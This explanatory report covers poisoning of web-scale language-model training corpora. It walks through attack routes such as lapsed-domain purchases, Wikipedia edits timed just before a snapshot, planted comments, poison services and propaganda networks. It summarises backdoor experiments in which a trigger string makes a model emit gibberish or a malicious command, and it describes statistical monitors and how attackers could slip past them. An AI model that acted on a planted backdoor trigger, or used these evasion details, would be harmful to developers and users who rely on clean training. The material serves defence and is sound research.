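# Detecting Suspicious Changes in Web-Scale AI Training Data

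## How public web text becomes training data, and what poisoning it means

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across trillions of words of sample text, most of which developers take from the public web. The full collection is called the corpus, and each identifiable origin within it, such as a website, a language edition of Wikipedia or a code-hosting service, is a source. Nobody can read a corpus of this size, and on much of the web any stranger can add a page, a comment or an edit. An attacker can use this to poison the corpus, which means adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

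### From a web page to a training run

The website of a dog-walking service in Louisville is one of roughly 506,000 domains that Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled from the crawlable web for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The owner decides what the site says and can rewrite it at any time. The owner can also turn automated collectors away with a small file named robots.txt, which tells them which parts of the site to leave alone. Control is looser elsewhere, since volunteers edit Wikipedia and readers add comments under articles and blog posts.

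Common Crawl, a foundation that collects part of the web every month and gives the result away, does most of the copying. Each monthly archive is a snapshot, a dated copy that later training uses. If the dog walker corrects a mistake the day after the crawler's visit, the snapshot still contains the mistake. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive for that month holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. The foundation truncates any file larger than 5 MiB, and it keeps a public list of the publishers who have sent it legal requests to opt out.

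From here on, the model's developer controls the process, usually out of public view. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released its Olmo 3 models together with their training data, a collection named Dolma 3. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the curation pipeline, the automatic steps that turn the raw crawl into the corpus, and gives a count at almost every stage.

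Olmo 3's developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from mid-2013 to December 2024, and extracted the running text from each page. Extraction already discards a lot of text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that readers' comments mostly survive it, while the text of automatically placed advertisements never does. The Olmo 3 snapshots yielded 252.6 billion documents after this step, many of them repeated captures of the same page.

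Filters then removed most of the documents. A blocklist of words in web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed only about 1% of the pool. Length rules removed far more, rejecting 103.4 billion documents as too short or too long. Other rules removed pages full of symbols, pages that repeated themselves, and pages with little text left after stock phrases such as "items in cart" were deleted. A language classifier removed pages that did not appear to be in English. About 38.7 billion documents remained, or about 15% of the pool. A dog walker's page with a phone number and three prices would probably fail on length, but one with several paragraphs about the owner and the dogs might well pass.

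Removing duplicates took away three quarters of what remained. The developers first kept a single copy of any text that recurred exactly. Next they grouped near-copies, documents whose word sequences overlap by about 80% or more, and kept the most recently crawled one from each group. Someone who alters a few lines of an old page shortly before the last crawl can therefore replace years of clean versions with the altered one. A last pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or longer out of the 9.7 billion documents that were left.

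A classifier then sorted these documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of estimated quality. The developers dropped the lowest 40% of every topic and let documents in the best tiers appear up to seven times. To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared the results. The training run for the finished models used 3.15 billion web documents.

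No one checks whether a page is true at any point in this process. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cleaning filters on material from Poison Fountain, a service that gives AI crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. About two thirds of its code samples had invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed through a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of real source code. They also tested the output of crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of this output survived filtering unchanged, but 91.9% survived after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. Common Crawl copied one tarpit page in early 2025, and that page is now in FineWeb, a ready-made corpus. Anyone who trains on FineWeb also relies on its maintainers, who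 chose its snapshots and filters.

Graf and colleagues write an attacker's chances as a product, in which each factor assumes that the step before it has succeeded:

P(included) = P(placed on a page) × P(captured) × P(not filtered out)

Site owners control the first factor, the crawler's operator and the text extractor determine the second, and the developer's filters determine the third. The attacker has little direct control over any of them and can only compensate for a low chance of success by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting n documents into the corpus takes about n/p attempts. For comments, the estimate of p was 0.13%, so 100 poisoned documents would take about 77,000 attempts. An alarm might detect activity on that scale, although the attacker could scatter the comments over very many sites.

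### Lists of addresses and shared snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between distributed and centralised datasets. A distributed dataset is a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Maintainers choose this form because storing the content would cost too much or raise privacy or copyright problems. In a centralised dataset, the curator copies the content once and everyone downloads that copy. Common Crawl and the regular Wikipedia snapshots are centralised, so the text in language-model corpora usually comes from centralised datasets.

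The two forms are open to tampering at different times. Let *t* be the time when the maintainer collected a page. The user of an address list fetches the page at a later time *t′*, so that user's copy includes any changes the site's owner, or a new owner, made between *t* and *t′*. Changes made after *t* cannot affect a snapshot, but it can capture a bad edit made shortly before. If moderators need time Δ to find and undo a bad edit, one made between *t* − Δ and *t* gets into the snapshot and stays there. On Wikipedia, Δ averages a few minutes, which is long enough for an attacker who knows *t*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in data-security guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, attributes both weaknesses to the fact that the people who assemble these datasets do not control the pages in them.

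### What one open corpus contains

Sources contribute unevenly to Dolma 3. The middle column below gives each source's share of the 9.97 billion documents available to Olmo 3's developers, and the right-hand column its share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the mix they trained on.

| Source | Share of available documents | Share of tokens in the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 97.0% | 76.1% |
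| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.067% | 0.04% |

Wikipedia is the source people think of first, and it is easy to watch because it keeps a public record of edits, but it makes up less than a thousandth of the documents. The 97% from Common Crawl comes from tens of millions of separate sites, most of them tiny. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how well other sites link to them and found that the two lowest groups held 99% of domains and about 70% of pages, with a median of 9 to 28 pages per domain. Sites this small have very little history against which to judge a new page.

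The two columns differ partly because documents vary in length and partly because of the developers' choices. For example, they used the code roughly three times over, so its share of the training mix is a poor measure of how much code there was to collect. Anyone who monitors a corpus for changes in its make-up needs to know which of the two quantities they are measuring, or they will mistake a developer's decision for a change on the web.

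### Backdoors, beliefs and plain pollution

Some poisoning, such as Poison Fountain's faulty code, is meant to spoil training data in general. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted a harmless backdoor in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Invented chats made up 0.1% of the data. In each, the user's message contained a certain string of characters and the assistant replied with gibberish. Even after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, the models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time when the prompt contained the string. Without it, their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models, so a tester who did not know the trigger would see nothing wrong.

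In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the same share of poisoned text, 0.1%, led an AI agent that works through a computer's command line to run a malicious command. An ordinary piece of text could serve as the trigger, and the backdoor persisted through every later stage of training. The poison worked best when it stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in normal prose, which common filters have more trouble catching.

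Belief manipulation changes how a model answers questions about a subject for every user, without needing a trigger. The same 2024 experiments included models trained to prefer one printer brand to another, and one trained to treat California as larger than Texas. When asked, that model gave California's area as 126,500 square miles and Texas's as 121,500, although Texas is more than 50% larger than California. Such effects can fade with further training on clean data. After Graf and colleagues planted a preference between two rival companies and then trained the models on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

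A great deal of unwanted text gets into corpora without any attacker. Supply-chain guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with agencies from seven other countries lists low-quality data separately from poisoning and describes it as "not an intentional attack". *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) puts such pollution at between 35% and 80% of the Chinese-language part of Common Crawl across six snapshots from 2021 to 2026. Adult content alone accounted for 69% in the worst snapshot. Machine-written text can also be unwanted, though plenty of it is harmless. After correcting for the errors of AI detectors, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The figure was near zero before 2022 and has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January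 2025.

Pollution and poisoning differ in intent, which can't be seen on the page. A spam campaign can enlarge a website or skew a corpus towards one topic, just as an attack can. Tarpits fall in between, since their operators want to waste a crawler's time and may not care what any model learns.

### Depending on pages that others can change

In security, a supply chain is the set of parts an organisation depends on that others make and can change. For example, a program that uses a stranger's code library takes on whatever the stranger puts into the next version. Definitions differ on whether an AI model's supply chain includes its training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "supply-chain adversary" for someone who tampers with model files or software packages, and classes an attacker who influences training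 data separately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners count training data as part of the chain, along with models, software and hardware. The wider sense suits web text better, because so many people handle the text before it reaches a model. Olmo 3's scientific papers, for example, came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text came from an earlier corpus and dates from March 2023, so a bad edit captured in that copy would have gone into a model released more than two years later.

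A software library normally has version numbers and a maintainer who can announce a fault, but an ordinary web page has neither. Its users can mainly see that a source has changed. It may have doubled in size or taken up a new subject, or the text of an old page may be different. Can such changes warn the people who rely on the source before they train on it? An early warning matters because a poisoned model may have to be retrained from the start, and the whole training process for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days and cost an estimated $2.75 million. The long delay between snapshot and training leaves time to check. But the web also changes a great deal without attackers. Of the 2.14 billion pages that Paris and colleagues count for August 2026, 0.7 billion had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before.

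## How attackers change public sources, and the traces they leave

Some attacks on a corpus require changing more of the web than others. Publishing thousands of new pages makes a source grow, but replacing one image with another doesn't change its size. Unexpected growth or shrinkage is a volume signal, and an unexpected change in the shares of topics, languages, styles or sources within a corpus is a composition signal. Several known attacks produce almost no signal of either kind, so an observer has to look for altered content at an existing address, a change of owner, or edits clustered around a particular hour.

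### Buying domains that a dataset still lists

Domain names are leased, and when a lease lapses anyone can take over the name. A dataset that lists web addresses, such as LAION-5B, keeps pointing to the lapsed domain, so the new owner decides what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning.

The buyer cannot add addresses to the list or change the captions beside them, but this matters little. Researchers trained an image-recognition model on a local copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, after replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) for each picture they wanted the model to get wrong. The model mislabelled 60% of those pictures.

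In 2022 they also looked up the domains hosting the images in ten datasets and found that older datasets tended to have more lapsed domains. In LAION-400M, from 2021, 0.71% of images were on lapsed domains, compared with 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or in the larger COYO-700M (about 75,000). COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, 30 August 2022, an attacker could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

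Buying a lapsed domain only affects people who download the images afterwards. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six such domains from each dataset, answered every request with "not found", and logged the traffic. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

None of this changes the volume of data, because the list keeps its length and each address still returns an image. But the image changes, and so does the date of the domain's last purchase in public registration records. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that showed both changes. They checked every domain that hosted more than ten images in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals. They found one such domain when they compared the images by appearance. It belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement.

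LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images, only numerical summaries of them. By August 2022, some 183 million images no longer closely matched their summaries, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of these. The researchers looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. Flagging every domain with a changed image would have flagged three quarters of the domains in the dataset. Flagging only those that had also changed owner narrows the search a great deal, but misses attackers who break into a website without changing its registration.

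These findings describe 2022 and 2023. The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader reject an altered image. Text corpora mostly come from snapshots, and someone who buys a web address with years of harmless history can still put text into the next crawl. A filter that accepts sites based on their past record would probably accept the new owner's text too.

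### Editing Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live pages, so most people who train on it start from its snapshots, which preserve any bad edit made just before the page was copied. Carlini and colleagues called deliberately timing an edit this way frontrunning. The attacker doesn't have to buy anything, but controls the article only until somebody notices.

The attack works only if the article is copied before an editor reverts the malicious change. Copying the English Wikipedia took most of a day and went through the articles in a regular order, so the researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. They made no edits themselves. Instead, they estimated the chances of success from the public record of edits between January 2021 and June 2022, identifying reversions by the words editors use in their comments.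 Half of the reversions came within five minutes, but 32% took longer than an hour, and the average was about two and a half hours.

An edit can miss the snapshot by coming too late, after the article has been copied, or too early, so that a moderator removes it first. The estimate combines the two:

share captured = average over all articles of (1 if the edit precedes the copy, otherwise 0) × P(no one has reverted it by then)

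With the best timing, a malicious edit to an English Wikipedia article had a 6.5% chance, roughly one in fifteen, of ending up in a snapshot. The researchers described the figure as the share of articles an attacker could poison, but it is more useful as the odds for a single edit. Poisoning that share would require editing every article once, and the researchers acknowledge that rate limits and bans would stop anyone who tried. They also assumed only one attempt per article, but a patient attacker with a short list of targets could try again at the next snapshot.

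Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions that the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so poisoning does more damage there.

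Frontrunning barely changes the amount of text, because an edit may only add a sentence or replace one date with another. The public edit history records the edit and its reversal with their times, so a sizable campaign should show up there as an excess of reverted edits shortly before each article was copied. A single edit of this kind looks like ordinary vandalism. The snapshot holds only one version of each article, so a developer who has nothing else cannot see that anyone reverted the edit. To find it, the developer has to compare the snapshot with the article as it stood a day or so later, which the edit history makes possible even years afterward.

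All these estimates concern edits that moderators catch. If a false statement is plausible enough to survive moderation, the attacker doesn't need to time the edit, and it leaves only an ordinary entry in the page's history. Holding back a snapshot until moderators have had time to work would remove many of the crude edits but not the plausible ones.

### Commenting on other people's pages

Attackers who buy domains or edit Wikipedia need to know which pages a dataset will use, but those who post comments can spread them across ordinary web pages and rely on some of those pages reaching the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this happens by measuring each factor in their formula for inclusion, a method they call HALFLIFE.

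They began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of these pages they replaced the real comments with invented questions and answers, about 37 words in all on average, and ran the text extractor that Olmo 3's developers had used. The planted text came through in 71.9% of cases. The filters followed. Rules on length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which multiplies out to 5.5%. The whole chain is then:

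3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

To check that a posted comment ends up in a page's text, the researchers posted comments on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments in their sample. They did not plant comments on any real site.

Most of the loss comes from filters that score a page as a whole, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the page it is on. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, not much higher than the rate for poisoned pages. The researchers also had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds to get them through, but this helped little.

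Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to poison that share. A smaller goal is more realistic. They set the target at 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments, and estimate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages to reach it. At 0.13%, the number would be about 190,000.

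If an attacker tried 190,000 pages, comments would appear on only about 6,500 of them, or 3.4%, because most would have nowhere to post. The true effort is probably higher than this estimate suggests. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. An attacker without accounts would have to try about four times as many pages to get about the same number of comments. Stored pages also don't show spam protection that runs on a site's server, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Olmo 3's.

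An attacker who spread 6,500 short comments over thousands of sites would not noticeably change the size of any of them. The trace would be a few dozen new words on a page that had otherwise stopped changing. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with new comments as riskier. This would also flag every page where people are still commenting, so it could only help choose pages for closer inspection.

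The comparison also has to come early in the pipeline, because the extractor turns the page into plain text and removes the code that separates a comment from the article above it. In the researchers' example, the commenter's name just appears on its own line before the comment. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. When the researchers tried this on planted text, 65.3% of the claims that one company was better than its rival survived, but only 6.7% of the trigger strings did. The rewriting therefore removes many backdoors, but it also rewords the claims that survive, which makes it harder to connect them by searching for repeated phrases.

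### Why adverts fail as a route

Words in adverts never reach the extracted text because of the way adverts load. Advertising otherwise looks like a more convenient way to put words on other people's pages, since an advertiser can buy space on a great many sites at once and the site owners don't approve each advert. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text adverts. In 92.9% of the slots, the page held only an empty placeholder, which a visitor's browser fills by running a script. Common Crawl stores the page as the server sends it and doesn't run the script. The other slots held code that the researchers could not classify, apart from a few that held image banners.

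Fetching 10,000 of the pages again, this time with a browser that ran scripts, hardly changed the result. Three quarters of the slots now held an advert, but it sat in a frame that browsers isolate from the rest of the page, so its text did not become part of the page's text. Readable text appeared in 5.6% of the slots. About two thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advert fills the space, and the rest was stray program code.

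The finding covers adverts that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles and other paid material that a publisher approves. Such material may well reach a corpus as ordinary text, but an attacker would have to persuade publishers one by one, which makes this route hard to use on a large scale.

### Feeding crawlers false or endless text

Website owners control everything a crawler receives from their sites, and some use that control against AI training. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes how owners hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to what the project calls "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data". Owners can also set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain while human visitors still see the normal site.

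Poison Fountain writes a new document for each request. When Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, 98% were unique. The new documents can make a small site grow quickly, and they also change what the site seems to be about. Of 50 text documents the researchers sampled, 41 were written as technical documentation and seven as news. If the dog walker in Louisville signed up, a crawler might collect page after page of programming advice from the site. This change in composition would be a clear signal, but only to somebody who knew what the site used to contain.

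Timing may offer another clue, because unrelated sites that rely on the service could change style on the same day when its generator is updated. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any action by the site owners. The service's own address also returns generated text for every request, including one for robots.txt.

Searching a corpus for known pieces of the poison doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues tried to find distinctive strings that would identify the service's output elsewhere, but each error they had confirmed by hand occurred only once in the 2,000 documents. The strings that did recur, such as licence notices and the names of real functions, were harmless and also appear in genuine code. The researchers had to trace the material through crawl records, which show where a document came from and when.

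Crawler tarpits make a site grow even more, because each page they generate links to others that do not exist until the crawler requests them. Zhang and colleagues ran a tarpit called Iocaine on their own machine alongside a control site made of real text, with the same page size and number of links per page. Their crawler finished the control site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it found 4.37 new addresses per request and still had 5,053 left to visit when it reached the limit of 1,500 requests. The recorded size of such a site therefore depends mainly on how long the crawler continues, and a low limit per site will hide most of the growth.

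A site can also gain addresses faster than it gains text. A tarpit called Nepenthes gives each address its own text, and 511 captures of it in Common Crawl contained 495 distinct documents. By contrast, a blogger's home-made tarpit reused a small stock of pages, one of them under 13 addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Counting pages before removing duplicates would show both sites growing, but counting afterwards would miss much of the blogger's growth.

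Attackers can do the same to code hosts. A tool called Slopinator packs faulty code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, where anyone can add a repository. The trace is an increase in new repositories, but a few hundred more would be hard to notice amid the normal growth of such a large site.

### Publishing in bulk

A network of websites can also publish huge amounts of text under its own name, without deceiving crawlers. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of sites that repost pro-Russian material for readers in many countries. CEDMO, a digital media research centre in Central Europe, analysed more than 4.3 million of the network's articles and found that up to 75% of the material came from the messaging service Telegram. Reposting on this scale is largely automatic, so each article costs very little.

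The network grows by adding hosts as well as articles. According to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a section aimed at the United States appeared on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. Four days later, sections named after Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron, NATO and the EU appeared within three hours of each other. Another 28 followed between 3 December and 8 January. Anyone who keeps a list of hosts by date can easily spot a burst of new ones under one domain.

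A propaganda network can publish millions of articles a year without noticeably changing the total size of a web crawl. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Common Crawl put its October 2026 archive at 2.16 billion pages. If that one archive had captured a full year's output, the network would have made up about 0.17% of it, too little to notice in the total. The growth stands out only when an observer counts each source separately. Even then, the network's habit of moving between domains makes changes hard to judge, because a host that appeared last week has no baseline, or record of past behaviour, for comparison.

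Bulk publishing also leaves traces on sites that the network doesn't control. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, identified 919 outside sites that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025, and CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* describes citations of the network in Wikipedia. These links bring the material into more reputable sources, where one more citation looks like normal editing. An observer can also trace the links back to a new domain that many sites have suddenly begun to cite.

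### Routes and traces compared

The table leaves out automatically placed adverts, since their text does not reach the corpus.

| Route | Volume | Composition | Altered content | Ownership | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying lapsed domains | None | Little or none | Yes, at old addresses | New owner | Content changes after the purchase |
| Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot | Hardly any | Hardly any | Yes, until someone reverts it | No change | Reverted edits bunched just before copying |
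| Commenting on other people's pages | A few dozen words per page | Hardly any | New text on old pages | No change | New comments between two crawls |
| Services that feed crawlers false text | Growth on each site that takes part | Shift towards documentation and code | Different text at each visit | No change | Unrelated sites may change on the same day |
| Crawler tarpits | Rapid growth, up to the crawler's limit | More incoherent text or lists of links | Mostly new pages | No change | Starts when the owner installs the tarpit |
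| Networks that publish in bulk | Strong growth, spread over many hosts | More text on a few political subjects | Mostly new pages | New hosts, often under one domain | Bursts of new hosts, sometimes near an election |

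## Measuring unexpected change in size and composition

A website that grows by 30% between two snapshots may be under attack, or its owner may have uploaded twenty years of old newsletters. The growth is unexpected only if the site does not normally grow that fast. Judging this requires a baseline, which is the record of the source's past behavior, and a model of how far the source tends to stray from that record by chance. An observer can then call a change unexpected if, under the model, the probability of a change at least that large is below a small threshold, such as 1 in 1,000. Someone using a different baseline or model may not find the same growth unusual.

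A statistical test can show only that a change is anomalous, meaning unexpected. The change is suspicious if other evidence also fits an attack, such as a new owner, machine-written text, or edits that cluster just before a snapshot. It is malicious only if somebody made it to do harm. The speculator's domain that Carlini and colleagues came across was suspicious but not malicious. A few dozen comments planted by an attacker are malicious, but that number is too ordinary for a test of size to detect as anomalous.

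### Growth in a single source

If nₜ is the number of documents from a source in snapshot *t*, the log growth since the previous snapshot is

gₜ = ln(nₜ / nₜ₋₁)

For small changes this is close to the ordinary percentage, so a g of 0.01 means growth of about 1%. Logarithms are convenient here because growth over several months is simply the sum of the monthly figures. A source that doubles and then halves gets +0.69 and −0.69, which cancel. The standard score compares g with the source's own history. It uses the average past growth, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which is the typical distance of a month's growth from that average:

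zₜ = (gₜ − μ) / σ

A hypothetical source has log growth averaging 0.01 a month, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it grows from 100,000 to 130,000 documents in one month, then g = ln(1.3) = 0.262, and z = (0.262 − 0.01) / 0.05, which is about 5. If monthly growth followed a normal distribution, a score this high would occur less than once in three million months. Real websites jump far more often than that, because organisations merge sites and put archives online, so a z of 5 is more safely read as "far outside this source's record" than as a probability. A busy forum whose growth has a standard deviation of 0.30 could add the same 30% and score only 0.8.

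*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at Amazon that applies this kind of test to business data. The system keeps a running mean and standard deviation of a dataset's past measurements. In the paper's example, a video-streaming service adds new log records at regular intervals. The system issues a warning when the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from the previous mean, and an error when it is more than four. The invented surge would count as an error under those limits.

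The score works poorly for small and new sources. If the dog walker in Louisville has ten pages and adds three, g is again 0.262, although the change isn't worth investigating. Most domains are about that small. For a source that did not exist last month, g is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Even an established source has a short history when snapshots are monthly. With twelve months of growth figures, the estimate of σ is uncertain by about 20%, so a score of 5 could easily have been 4 or 6.

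### Small rises that add up

A test that looks at one month at a time forgets everything before it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of methods for noticing a change as data arrive, calls this "information loss". The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in the 1950s, the cumulative sum test, which carries evidence forward from month to month:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

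The sum starts at zero. Each month the observer adds the new standard score, z, and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. In ordinary months z is near zero, so the sum falls, but never below zero. Several moderately high scores in a row push it up, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit, h. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, users generally set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly, measured in standard deviations. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects sources that shrink.

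The table follows the same invented source, again starting from 100,000 documents, over seven months as someone adds pages more gradually. Here k is 0.5 and h is 5.

| Month | Documents | Log growth g | Standard score z | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108,300 | 0.080 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 112,700 | 0.040 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 126,500 | 0.115 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 139,100 | 0.095 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 138,400 | −0.005 | −0.3 | 3.0 |
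| 6 | 156,000 | 0.120 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 169,900 | 0.085 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

No single month reaches a score of 3, so a test with the Amazon example's warning level would never raise a warning. The sum passes 5 in month 7. By then the source has grown by 70%, compared with about 7% expected from its history.

According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, the test at these settings runs on average for about 465 steps between false alarms and takes about 10 steps to catch a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A single-step test with its limits at three standard deviations averages about 370 steps between false alarms and takes about 44 to catch the same rise. With monthly snapshots, the first test would take about ten months to catch the rise, and the single-step test more than three and a half years. Both sets of figures assume that growth is normally distributed and that one month's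 growth does not affect the next.

The cumulative sum is worse at detecting sudden jumps. The 30% surge has a score of about 5.05, which raises the sum from zero to 4.55, just short of the limit. If growth then returns to normal, the sum drifts back down without triggering an alarm. An observer who wants to detect both patterns has to run both tests. Neither test is much use for detecting growth that exceeds the usual rate by less than k each month.

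### Baselines that have to move

All these scores depend on μ and σ, which become inaccurate when the baseline is old. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) compared each year's text with the first year's in three ready-made corpora drawn from Common Crawl, going back to 2013. The differences in topics and in the mix of parts of speech grew almost every year. A monitor that kept 2013 as its baseline would therefore report a larger anomaly almost every year, even without an attack. The usual solution is a moving baseline that uses only the last year or two of data.

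The sharpest change came in 2017, when the number of distinct hosts doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. That year Common Crawl widened its coverage to addresses within two links of a list of the million most popular domains. This decision would have set off an alarm on the number of hosts.

Banks have long had the same problem. They score loan applicants with models built on past customers, and they regularly check whether current customers still resemble past ones. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a score that counts recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although the customers are the same people as before. The tests cannot distinguish this from a real change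 in the customers, so a person has to find the reason.

A surge that enters a moving baseline can make later surges harder to detect. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns users of its data-quality service that the service treats a detected anomaly as normal in later runs unless someone explicitly excludes it. Suppose the invented source's baseline consists of twelve ordinary months, and the month of the 30% surge is then added. The mean rises from 0.010 to 0.029 and the standard deviation from 0.050 to 0.085. An identical surge the following month would score 2.7, below the warning level of three. An attacker willing to trigger one alarm could therefore add the rest of the poison without triggering another. It is safer to keep flagged months out of the baseline until someone has explained them, or to build the baseline from medians, which a single extreme month barely changes.

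### Shares within a corpus

A corpus can also change its make-up without growing at all. To measure this, the observer divides it into groups, such as sources, topics or languages, and compares each group's share now, pⱼ, with its share in the baseline, qⱼ. Banks mostly use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The sum runs over all groups, and each group adds a positive amount if its share has changed and zero if it has not. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the same index in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ), which measures how badly the mixture Q describes data that follow P. The divergence depends on which mixture comes first, and the index is the sum of both versions, D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P).

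As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead, and du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the number of documents and groups affects how large a value can arise by chance alone.

Now let one source double its share of a corpus from 2% to 4%, while everything else shrinks in proportion from 98% to 96%:

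(0.04 − 0.02) × ln(0.04 / 0.02) + (0.96 − 0.98) × ln(0.96 / 0.98) = 0.0139 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.014

The result is about a seventh of 0.1, the lowest customary limit. Splitting the other 98% of the corpus into smaller groups does not change the total, as long as those groups shrink in proportion. The source would have to grow from 2% to about 8.6% of the corpus before the index passed 0.1.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence does no better here. It compares each mixture with M, the average of the two:

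JS = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

For the doubled source, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0018. Its advantage is that it can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, whereas the stability index becomes infinite as soon as a group appears that had no share in the baseline. Every monthly crawl contains new hosts, so an index over individual hosts would be infinite every month. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the two and notes that the divergence is more stable but less sensitive to shifts.

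A test of statistical significance errs in the opposite direction, by flagging changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers go from 50% men to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard test gives a 0.15% probability of a difference this large arising by chance, and so rejects the hypothesis of no change, although few bankers would care about half a percentage point. A corpus has billions of documents, so practically any two snapshots would differ significantly.

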